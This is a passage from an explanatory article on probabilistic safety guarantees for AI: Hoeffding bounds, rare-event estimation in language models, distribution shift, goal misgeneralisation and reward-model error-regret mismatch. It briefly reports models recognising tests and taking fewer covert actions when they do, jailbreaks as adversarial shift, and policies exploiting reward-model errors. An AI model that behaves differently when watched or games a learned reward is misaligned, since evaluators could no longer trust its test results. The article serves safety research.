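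Testing is still useful. Littlewood argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that testers can scientifically justify claims of relatively modest reliability. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

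Language models are also easier to test than aircraft. A developer can run 3 million queries in parallel, which may be enough to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. Deciding which responses are failures is harder. An automated judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would produce 30,000 false alarms in 3 million, which people would have to check. If the judge also misses half of the real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

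### Losses that hide severity

A loss capped at 1 can give a typo and a death the same score. AISI contrasts a typo in a patient's discharge note with a recommendation to take 100 times the correct dose of a drug. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 discharge notes and assigns a loss of 1 to each note with an error. If 200 notes contain an error, the limit is 3.2%, as it was for the robot, whether the errors are typos or lethal doses.

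The hospital could instead count a typo as 1 unit and a death as 1,000,000. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the largest possible loss, L:

margin = L · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 notes, raising the maximum loss from 1 unit to a million raises the margin from 0.012 units per note to about 12,000, even if the test contained only typos and the observed average was 0.02. Reducing the margin to 0.012 again would take a trillion times as many notes. Dividing every loss by a million, so that losses fit between 0 and 1 again, does not help. The margin returns to 0.012, but a typo now counts for only a millionth of a unit, so the margin still equals about 12,000 typos per note.

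Bounding the two kinds of error separately works better. If no note in the test contained a lethal dose, the rule of three bounds the rate of lethal doses at 0.03%, so they contribute at most 300 units per note to the expected loss. Typos contribute at most about 0.03. Almost all of the bound on expected loss therefore comes from an event that never occurred in the test. Lowering the bound for lethal doses to 0.03 as well would require testing 100 million notes without finding a lethal dose.

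If the loss has no maximum, testing alone cannot put a finite upper limit on the average loss, because an event too rare to appear in the sample could be bad enough to raise the average to any level.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

In 2021, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, distinguished between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. In a low-stakes setting, a few decisions have little effect on their own, so only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters, and its developers have time to notice mistakes and retrain it. In a high-stakes setting, a single error can cause large-scale harm.

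A limit on average loss is close to what a developer needs in a low-stakes setting. A spam filter that misplaces 2% of messages is a nuisance, and its owner can correct it next month. In a high-stakes setting, the main concern is rare catastrophic failure, which the same limit does not rule out. The stakes depend on the setting as well as on the model. For example, a pharmacist who checks every dose makes a model's dosing errors much less dangerous.

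The distinction matters for scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge. For some oversight methods, researchers have proved that a property such as honesty holds in all but a small fraction ε of cases. If ε is 0.1%, a system with 100 million uses a day can violate the property 100,000 times a day without contradicting the proof. An attacker may also be able to steer those violations towards the cases where they do the most damage. AISI lists finding ways to restrict what systems can do in the remaining ε of cases as an open problem.

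One option is to limit the harm that the worst error can cause. If the hospital's dispensing software rejects any dose above a set maximum, a 100-fold overdose never reaches the patient, whatever the model writes. If the worst remaining dosing error has a loss of 1,000 units instead of 1,000,000, the rule-of-three contribution falls from 300 units per note to 0.3 without further testing. The hospital now depends on the dispensing software, but a fixed dose limit is much easier to verify than a language model.

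AISI also asks whether feedback could correct a system's candidate actions before it carries any of them out. This would adapt methods from online training, in which a system keeps learning during use. The system could also abstain from cases where it might do harm, but its developers would then lose its responses to the difficult cases, which they need for further training.

### Bounds on quantiles and tail averages

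Testers can also bound the highest losses directly. A quantile bound limits the loss that only a given share of cases exceeds. Suppose one case in 1,000 has a loss at or above a certain level. The probability that 3,000 independent cases all stay below that level is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The highest loss in a test of 3,000 cases is therefore an upper bound on that level, with about 95% confidence. This argument requires i.i.d. cases, but it works even if losses have no maximum. It does not limit how bad the worst one in 1,000 cases can be.

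A tail average, or conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss over the worst share α of cases. Since losses are never negative, these cases cannot contribute more than the entire expected loss R, so the tail average is at most R/α. In the hospital example, lethal doses could make up 0.03% of all notes, which is three-tenths of the worst 0.1%, so the tail average for that 0.1% is at most about 300,000 units. A tail average makes severe outcomes more visible, but bounding it from a test still requires a maximum loss.

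### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Going beyond the rule of three requires more information than a count of failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The tests used language models with one, two or four layers and eight artificial distributions of input text. The rare event was that the model ranked a particular token, a word or piece of a word, as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model and compared its estimates with results from more than 4 billion random samples.

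Two of their methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution q that makes the rare output more common, then correct for the change:

P(rare output) = average over q of [ p(x)/q(x) if the output occurs, and 0 otherwise ],

where p(x) is the original probability of input x. If an input is 1,000 times as common under q, an occurrence on that input counts for only a thousandth. The estimate is right on average, but the method has to find inputs that trigger the output. The first version changes the probability of each input token separately. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations that matter only together.

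Wu and Hilton's other two methods extrapolate from ordinary samples. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the model's internal state just before the output into two parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair any first part with any second part, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. A simpler baseline assumes that the gap between the target token's score and the highest score follows a bell curve.

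The table converts the root-mean-square errors on a logarithmic scale into factors. A value of 5 means an estimate was typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell-curve baseline | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
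| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best, but these figures overstate every method's accuracy. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know those probabilities in deployment. On the same benchmark, they found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero, the most dangerous kind of error in a safety assessment.

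The new method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in 100 million, for example, is the product of eight steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The method fits a distribution to the model's internal states and uses it to move gradually towards states that produce the target token. It outperformed the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because its estimates tend to be too high. The new method relies on the fitted distribution being accurate in its tails, and some of its worst underestimates came from a poor fit there.

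These experiments concern single tokens and random inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies complete responses to a given query. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it always picked the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful response. To avoid so much sampling, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then corrected for the change with importance sampling. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires that the altered model can produce every harmful response the original could, and that the automated judge identifies harm correctly. The researchers checked their estimates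 against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which is too few to verify probabilities far below one in 10,000.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that samples from the original model rather than an altered one, but samples more from partial responses that seem likely to lead to the rare event. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, replaces sampling with calculations from the network's weights. So far, this method works for simple, untrained networks with random weights.

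All of these methods produce estimates rather than certificates. An estimate of one in a billion has no proved limit on how far it could be from the true value.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how close each test query came to causing a failure. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. The researchers converted it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assumed that at the top end the share of queries S(ψ) scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

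ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to rarer queries. For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when queries become ten times rarer. If the line continues, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold step, so one query in 10,000 has a probability of at least about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has at least about 1.7%.

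Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time with 900 queries and a deployment of 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

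The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the line stays straight far beyond the data. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found much worse results on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

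A rare kind of input can make the forecast wrong even when the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If one prompt in 100 million is of a dangerous kind, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment with 10 billion will contain about 100. The forecast then describes only the other prompts. A model can also match another on all ordinary tests and still behave differently on specially chosen inputs.

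Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, a password-guarding game and a grid with rare traps, this reduced the squared forecast error on new cases by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model less reduced the error by a median factor of 3.3 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

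## Choosing the distribution over which generalisation is measured

A policy's risk is defined only for a given distribution of cases. Suppose the warehouse robot fails on 0.1% of routine tasks, where the aisles are clear, and on 20% of unusual ones, where a person or a fallen box is in the way. If 1% of its tasks are unusual, its risk is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.3%. If 10% are unusual, its risk is about 2.1%.

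A tester who draws a very large sample from the first mix can correctly certify a failure rate close to 0.3%. In a warehouse with the second mix, the robot will fail seven times as often, even though it behaves the same way on each kind of task.

### Prompts, tasks, environments and trajectories

A case for an image classifier is an image with its label. Testers of an agent have to decide what counts as a case, and the risk depends on their decision.

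Evaluators can draw single prompts or camera images and score the agent's response to each. Such tests are easy to run, but a small error rate per response can mean a large one per task. If a task takes 500 decisions and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 39% of tasks contain a mistake. The agent's earlier actions also affect what it sees next. Images from an older robot's camera show the situations that robot got into, and a new policy may get into different ones.

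Testers can avoid both problems by drawing whole tasks and letting the agent finish each one. They can also draw whole environments, such as warehouses with different layouts, floors and staff, and measure the policy's average performance in each. Or they can draw trajectories, each the complete record of one run in one randomly drawn environment.

Suppose a robot never fails in 95% of warehouses but always fails in the other 5%, where the floors are too reflective for its cameras. A test of 10,000 episodes in one warehouse will probably contain no failures, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate for further episodes in that warehouse. But the test samples only one warehouse, so if p is the share of warehouses where the robot fails, solving (1 − p)¹ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 95% on p.

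### Guarantees for unseen environments

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) treats whole environments as the cases. Its algorithms train on a set of Markov decision processes and give probabilistic guarantees, under several definitions of safety, for new processes drawn from the same distribution. The i.i.d. assumption therefore applies to the environments. Twenty warehouses that volunteered for a pilot scheme would not meet it, because volunteers probably differ from later customers.

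In practice, testers also have to estimate how well the policy does in each environment. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the earlier analysis assumes that this performance is known exactly. Their own certificate limits the share of environments in which the policy performs well enough. With J(M) for the policy's expected performance in environment M, and B for a threshold that the user picks, the quantity of interest is

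S(B) = P( J(M) ≥ B ).

The calculation has three steps.

1. Draw n environments and run the policy several times in each. For each environment, use the runs to compute a lower limit on J(M) that is wrong with probability at most β.
2. Count how many of these lower limits reach B.
3. Allow for a few of the limits to be wrong, then use the binomial distribution to find the smallest value of S(B) that is compatible with the count at the chosen confidence level.

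Schnitzer and colleagues tested this on a small grid world, two simulated walking and running robots whose mass and size varied, and a navigation problem with changing instructions. They compared the certificates with estimates from 10 million runs in each domain. The certified share was never too high and was close to the estimate where the policy was most reliable.

The number of sampled environments limits how strong such a certificate can be. Suppose a policy reaches the threshold in all 250 sampled environments, and the testers know this for certain. By the argument behind the rule of three, they can conclude with 99% confidence only that it falls short in at most 1.8% of environments. More runs in the same 250 environments would not lower that bound.

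A certificate for S(B) also differs from a limit on average risk. One robot might fail in 3% of episodes in every warehouse, while another always fails in 3% of warehouses and never elsewhere. Both have an average risk of 3%, but the first robot meets a 95% success threshold in every warehouse and the second meets it in only 97% of them. This difference may matter a great deal to a customer with a single warehouse.

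For a guarantee about a single future episode, testers can use all the runs from each environment if they first average them within that environment. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that testers can use only one run per environment, since runs in the same environment depend on one another. But the averages are i.i.d. numbers between 0 and 1 whose mean is the overall risk, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them. The sample size is still the number of environments.

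### Bounds for a shifted distribution

All of these guarantees hold only if new environments come from the same distribution, and Schnitzer and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work. Other theorems bound the risk under a deployment distribution Q using the risk under a certification distribution P and a measure of how far apart P and Q are. In the running example, 1% of tasks are unusual under P and 10% under Q, and the true risk under Q is 2.1%.

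The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Here the event is that a task is unusual, and the difference is 9 percentage points. Since no loss exceeds 1, moving 9% of the probability from one kind of task to another adds at most 9 points to the risk:

R_Q(π) ≤ R_P(π) + TV(P, Q).

The limit is therefore 0.3% plus 9 points, or 9.3%. It is over four times the true risk because the bound has to allow for a failure on every additional unusual task, but the robot fails on only a fifth of them. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) states a version with a divergence twice as large, which gives 18.3% here.

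They also note that nobody can accurately estimate this divergence from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. This is because total variation involves too large a class of events, as *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) also explains. The example avoids the difficulty by having just two kinds of task, whose frequencies are easy to count.

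Another bound uses the density ratio, the probability of a case under Q divided by its probability under P. The ratio is 10 for unusual tasks and about 0.91 for routine ones. The risk under Q is the average over P of the loss times the ratio, so if the ratio is never above M,

R_Q(π) ≤ M · R_P(π).

With M = 10, the bound is 3.0%. This is much closer to the true value because about two-thirds of the failures under P were on unusual tasks. If all of them had been on unusual tasks, the bound would have been exact.

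The density-ratio bound gives no limit if even one task in a million involves a machine that the certification distribution never includes, because the ratio for that task is infinite. Such tasks would raise the total variation bound by at most one in a million.

Domain adaptation is the study of learning from one distribution in order to predict on another. The best-known bound in this field, also from Ben-David and colleagues, restricts attention to the errors that a given class of classifiers can make:

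R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The term ½ d(P, Q) is the largest difference between P and Q in how often two classifiers from the class disagree. The last term, λ, is R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*), where h* is the classifier in the class with the smallest total error on the two distributions.

The proof compares h with h*. Under Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher under Q than under P. Under P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

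The bound covers yes-or-no answers, so suppose that each task requires the robot to judge whether an aisle is clear. If the class contains two classifiers that agree on every routine task and disagree on every unusual one, ½ d(P, Q) is 9 points, the same as the total variation. For a narrower class, ½ d(P, Q) might be 3 points, which would give a limit of 3.3% + λ.

Testers can estimate d(P, Q) without labels by training a classifier to tell certification inputs from deployment inputs. However, the theorem's sampling margin is over 500 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and a class whose VC dimension is 1,000.

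A larger unlabelled sample would reduce that margin, but unlabelled inputs alone cannot determine λ. The robot's own policy has a total error of 0.3% + 2.1% = 2.4%, so λ is at most 2.4% and the limit is at most 5.7%. But this calculation uses the 2.1% deployment risk, which the bound was supposed to limit.

λ can't be left out either. Suppose a yellow floor light means "clear" in the test warehouse and "blocked" in the next one, and the warehouses are otherwise identical. A robot that relies on the light makes no errors under P but is wrong every time under Q, even though d(P, Q) is zero because the inputs are the same. Every classifier that is right in one warehouse is wrong in the other, so λ is 100%, but discovering this requires knowing the correct answers in the new warehouse.

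In practice, researchers assume that λ is small whenever adaptation is possible, as *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) acknowledges. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) summarises 24 groups of bounds, 16 of which contain a term that, like λ, cannot be estimated. Newer versions can remove λ, but one in *On $f$-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) replaces it with the error that the correct labelling rule for one distribution makes on the other, which also depends on the labels in deployment.

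A simpler option for a tester who can recognise unusual tasks is to measure the failure rates on ordinary and unusual tasks separately, then weight them by the expected mix. A random sample of 10,000 tasks from P contains only about 100 unusual ones, too few to bring the margin on their failure rate below 12 percentage points. Deliberately testing 10,000 unusual tasks reduces that margin to 1.2 points. The two rates can be weighted for any mix, provided that the unusual tasks in deployment resemble those in the test.

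### Distributionally robust bounds

Testers who do not know the deployment distribution can choose a set of distributions and bound the highest risk under any distribution in the set. This distributionally robust bound applies to the deployment distribution if the set contains it, even if testers cannot identify it.

One common set contains every distribution whose density ratio to P is at most M. The worst distribution in the set puts as much probability as possible on the failures, so its risk is M times the risk under P, up to a maximum of 100%. This equals the average loss over the worst 1/M of cases under P. For the robot, the worst-case risk is 0.6% with M = 2, 3.0% with M = 10, 30% with M = 100, and 100% once M is above about 334.

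Another natural set contains every mix of routine and unusual tasks. The worst mix has only unusual tasks, so the worst-case risk is 20%. This limit requires no forecast of the mix, but it assumes that the failure rate for each kind of task stays the same.

The same robot can therefore get a limit of 0.6%, 3%, 20% or 100%, depending on the set. We cannot tell from the test results which set is right, because those results all come from P. Records of earlier shifts can help. If unusual tasks made up between 0.5% and 4% of the total in fifty other warehouses, a set that allows their share to grow tenfold looks cautious. This argument is weaker for a warehouse unlike those fifty, and deciding whether the next warehouse resembles them again takes judgement.

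### Why the deployment distribution is hard to name

Before release, nobody has a sample from the deployment distribution. Developers use substitutes, such as logs from an older system or requests from early testers. A more capable system may attract users with harder requests, so even accurate logs can have the wrong mix of easy and hard requests.

The distribution also varies between places and over time. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, cites neural networks that were trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new X-rays from the same one. He argues that no training programme can cover every situation, because the world changes and an agent may eventually meet something that was impossible during training. The certificates for safety judges and for models trained on verifiable rewards assume no such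 shift.

Some users choose inputs to make the system fail. An attacker who can make every task unusual raises the robot's failure rate to 20%, and to 100% if they can also work out which fifth of the unusual tasks cause failures. Plaut describes jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's safety training, as this kind of adversarial shift.

The system can change the distribution itself. Workers who learn that the robot always stops for people may start to walk in front of it, which makes blocked aisles more common. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general definition of risk for such cases. The distribution becomes a function D(π) of the policy, and the risk is

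R(π) = E[ ℓ(π, Z) ], with Z drawn from D(π).

Samples that testers collect before deployment come from a distribution produced by some other policy or by no policy. Training against a learned reward causes a related shift, because the policy begins to produce outputs unlike those the reward was fitted on.

A language model may also recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. It also found causal evidence that this awareness makes models less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. If a cue appears in every test and never in real use, the two distributions have no cases in common, so the total variation is 100% and the density ratio is infinite. Neither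 bound then gives a useful limit. More realistic tests can remove some of the cues, but it is hard to show that none are left.

One response is to restrict where the system may operate. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for agents based on language models. It borrows from self-driving cars the idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the guarantees hold. In its example, a robot in a care home may enter a dimly lit corridor at reduced speed but not a room where a clinical procedure is under way. If conditions fall outside the domain, a fallback policy restricts the plan or a person takes over.

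This rules out some new kinds of case but does not specify how often the permitted kinds occur. Two warehouses can fall within the same domain even if 1% of tasks are unusual in one and 10% in the other. Bensalem and colleagues list two open problems: estimating the probabilities from runs that are not i.i.d., and keeping guarantees useful as conditions drift.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

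Two policies with the same risk under P can have very different risks under Q. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) demonstrates this with groups of models that differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights. Within a group, the models did almost equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, but their results varied much more on stress tests, such as distorted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data.

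D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. Chance partly determines which of these models the developers get, and they cannot tell from an ordinary test score how it will behave after the data distribution shifts.

McCoy, Min and Linzen reported an extreme case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "the nurse thanked the driver" does not imply "the driver thanked the nurse". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

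An agent can also keep its skills after a shift but use them for the wrong purpose, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and tries to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. According to Plaut, the trained agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, still jumping and dodging competently.

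On levels with the coin at the end, a policy that seeks the coin and one that seeks the wall get the same rewards. A held-out test on such levels therefore gives both the same certificate, which is correct for that distribution. A description-length penalty could distinguish them, but it might well favour the wrong one, since "go right" is probably shorter to describe than "find the coin".

Plaut argues that the training data leave the goal ambiguous, so no learning method could identify it from those data alone. He compares this to a robot that has learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and then finds a vase there. Its training doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. More varied training can help, but developers have to know which feature to vary. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much less common when even a small share of the training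 levels had the coin in a random place.

Researchers later found the same kind of failure outside CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing reward. It had learned to follow its partner, a strategy that had always earned reward in training.

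### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If developers cannot specify the deployment distribution, they might at least detect when inputs fall outside the certification distribution. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, and the system can stop or call for help when the score is too high.

Plaut reports experiments he and his collaborators ran on the moved coin in CoinRun. At any step, the agent could hand over control for the rest of the level to a mentor, a trusted policy that knew the real goal. The researchers compared detection methods by the average reward each achieved at a given share of levels with a handover. In the baseline, the agent asked for help at random at the start of a level.

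Two of the more sophisticated detectors did no better than this baseline. One uses an ensemble of networks and treats their disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar input. The other, support vector data description (SVDD), fits a boundary around the training data and flags whatever falls outside it. Plaut suggests that such methods miss the shift because a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than those researchers usually test detectors on.

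The two best methods were simple, and even they had only moderate success. In one, the agent asked for help when it gave no action a high enough probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to have asked the longer a level went on. The second method worked because an agent stuck at the wall loses nothing by waiting. Plaut notes that it would not help if the wrong goal were harmful, since the agent could do the damage before asking.

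The experiments cover a single game, so they do not show that detectors fail in general. A detector that did well elsewhere would still have a version of the original problem, because its detection rate depends on the distribution of shifts used to test it. For example, a 99% detection rate on blurred images is not evidence that it would detect a moved coin.

### Mild shifts, new labels and simulators

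Many of the examples so far are deliberately hard, and defenders of certificates can reply that everyday shifts are often milder. Recht and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did best on the old test set generally did best on the new one too.

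*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) found that part of that drop came from a bias in how the new images were selected. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. That is still large compared with the sampling error. For the 50,000 images in the original test set, Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence is about half a point.

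Miller and colleagues (2021) studied the pattern across many models and datasets in *Accuracy on the Line*. After a standard rescaling, accuracy under a shift was often close to linear in accuracy on the original distribution. This held for several sets of photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. A developer who knows the line can forecast accuracy after the shift well from a test on the original distribution.

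The relationship has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weak correlations for some artificial image distortions and for tissue slides from a new hospital. Teney and colleagues found cases where models with higher accuracy on the original distribution did worse after the shift (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2023). The 100 copies of BERT are also a problem for the method, because their standard scores were almost identical.

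To fit the line, researchers need labelled data from the shifted distribution for at least some models. Baek and colleagues found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree often follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so researchers can use it to forecast accuracy on the shifted distribution from unlabelled inputs. However, all of these results concern average accuracy, and a line fitted to accuracies between 60% and 90% is weak evidence about a failure rate of one in a million.

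A more direct solution is to collect labelled cases from the new distribution and recompute the certificate. Zhu and colleagues' result for held-out problems also covers problems from a new distribution, so a Hoeffding margin is enough. For the robot, testing on 10,000 tasks, 10% of them unusual, would give a limit of about 3.3%. This is close to the density-ratio bound of 3.0% and requires no assumptions about the ratio.

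The drawback is that if the 10,000 tasks come from real use, the robot will have failed about 200 times before the new certificate is ready. This may be acceptable for misplaced boxes, but not for collisions with people. The certificate also covers only the mix of tasks at the time the testers collected them, so they have to repeat the work as the mix changes.

In some cases, a simulator can replace the i.i.d. assumption. Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, study a learner that sees one input per round and predicts a yes-or-no label. Each input may depend on all the earlier ones in any way. The learner can draw complete sequences from a simulator whose distribution P approximates the true distribution P*. If the correct labelling rule belongs to a class with VC dimension d, the expected cumulative regret over T rounds is, up to a constant factor, at most

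d · log T + dT/N + d · KL + KL · T / log(1 + N/T),

where N is the number of simulated sequences and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P*‖P) between the true process and the simulator. With a perfect simulator, KL is zero, and with enough simulated sequences only d · log T remains. This matches the best possible result for independent data.

The limit depends heavily on the simulator's quality. If the simulator produces 1% unusual tasks while the real warehouse has 10%, the divergence is about 0.14 per task. It adds up over independent tasks, reaching about 1,400 after 10,000 tasks. For any realistic number of simulated sequences, the last term in the bound then far exceeds the number of rounds, so the bound is vacuous. An error in the mix of tasks is as damaging here as it was for the original certificate.

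Voitovych and colleagues also prove that if no rule in the class fits all the labels, a learner that gets only complete sequences from the simulator can have regret that grows in proportion to T, even with a simple class and a perfect simulator. If the simulator can continue from whatever has happened so far, the regret is at most about √(dT(1 + KL)), whether or not any rule fits. Weather models and language models can often be used this way, but for some processes such continuations are much harder to compute than complete sequences.

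The theorem replaces independence with two other conditions: the labelling rule must stay the same throughout, and the learner's predictions must not influence the inputs. A weather forecaster comes close to meeting the second condition, but the warehouse robot does not, because every box it moves changes what it will see next.

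## When optimisation undoes a low test error

Training can itself cause a distribution shift. Many AI systems learn from a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a response or an action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from an existing language model, and developers fit the reward model to these comparisons. They then train a policy to get high scores from the reward model.

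The developers can certify the reward model's error on fresh responses from the same source. But the training that follows favours responses with high scores, which may be high either because the responses are good or because the reward model is wrong about them. The trained policy can therefore often produce kinds of response that were rare in the data used for the certificate.

### Error-regret mismatch

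*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) calls this failure an error-regret mismatch. The reward model has low error on the data distribution, but the policy trained with that model has large regret. The paper proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. It also proves the seemingly conflicting result that, for any fixed expected test error, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch.

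Suppose a policy must choose one of 1,000 actions, which appear equally often in the data. The reward model correctly predicts a reward of 0.9 for 999 of them, but it predicts 1 for the last, whose true reward is 0. The model's expected error is 0.001. A policy that maximises the predicted reward always takes the last action, so its regret is 0.9.

A test error below 0.0009 would have ruled this out. For the policy to choose the bad action, the reward model must either overrate that action by at least 0.9 or underrate all 999 good ones. The smallest expected error from either mistake is 0.9/1,000, or 0.0009.

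The same argument works for any one-step choice. Let m be the smallest share of the data that any action has, and ε the expected absolute error. The errors on any two actions add up to at most ε/m, since each has a weight of at least m in the average. If the policy picks action b over the best action a*, then b has at least as high a predicted reward, and

regret = r(a*) − r(b) ≤ [r(a*) − r̂(a*)] + [r̂(b) − r(b)] ≤ ε/m,

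where r is the true reward and r̂ the predicted one. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 in the example, the developers need an error of at most 0.0001.

The two results differ in whether the data distribution or the error is fixed first. For any given distribution that includes all the actions, some error above zero is low enough to guarantee low regret, but no error above zero is low enough for every distribution. For example, with an error of 0.0001, the regret can still be 0.9 if the bad action makes up only one in 10,000 cases.

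Developers can therefore infer little about the optimised policy from a test error unless they also know how rare the rarest relevant action is. By the rule of three, showing that the error is below 0.0009 takes about 3,300 test cases without any error. A language model can write so many different responses that the smallest share is practically zero, which makes the bound ε/m vacuous.

### Penalties for departing from the data

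The usual safeguard in RLHF is to penalise the policy for departing from the reference policy, the one that produced the data. KL regularisation does this by choosing the policy π that maximises

E[r̂(a)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy and the weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each action's original probability by e^(r̂(a)/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

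In the example, the odds of the bad action are e^(0.1/β) to 999, where β is the weight. With β = 0.1, the bad action has a probability of 0.27%, and the regret is about 0.002. With β = 0.01, the probability is about 96%, and the regret is 0.86. A modest change in the weight between these two values turns a nearly harmless policy into a very bad one.

A large β is safe here only because optimisation has nothing to gain. Suppose one of the 999 good actions were worth 1 and the reward model rated it correctly. It would have the same share of the data and the same predicted reward as the bad action, so the policy would choose both with the same probability at every β. Lowering β enough to favour the better action would favour the bad one equally.

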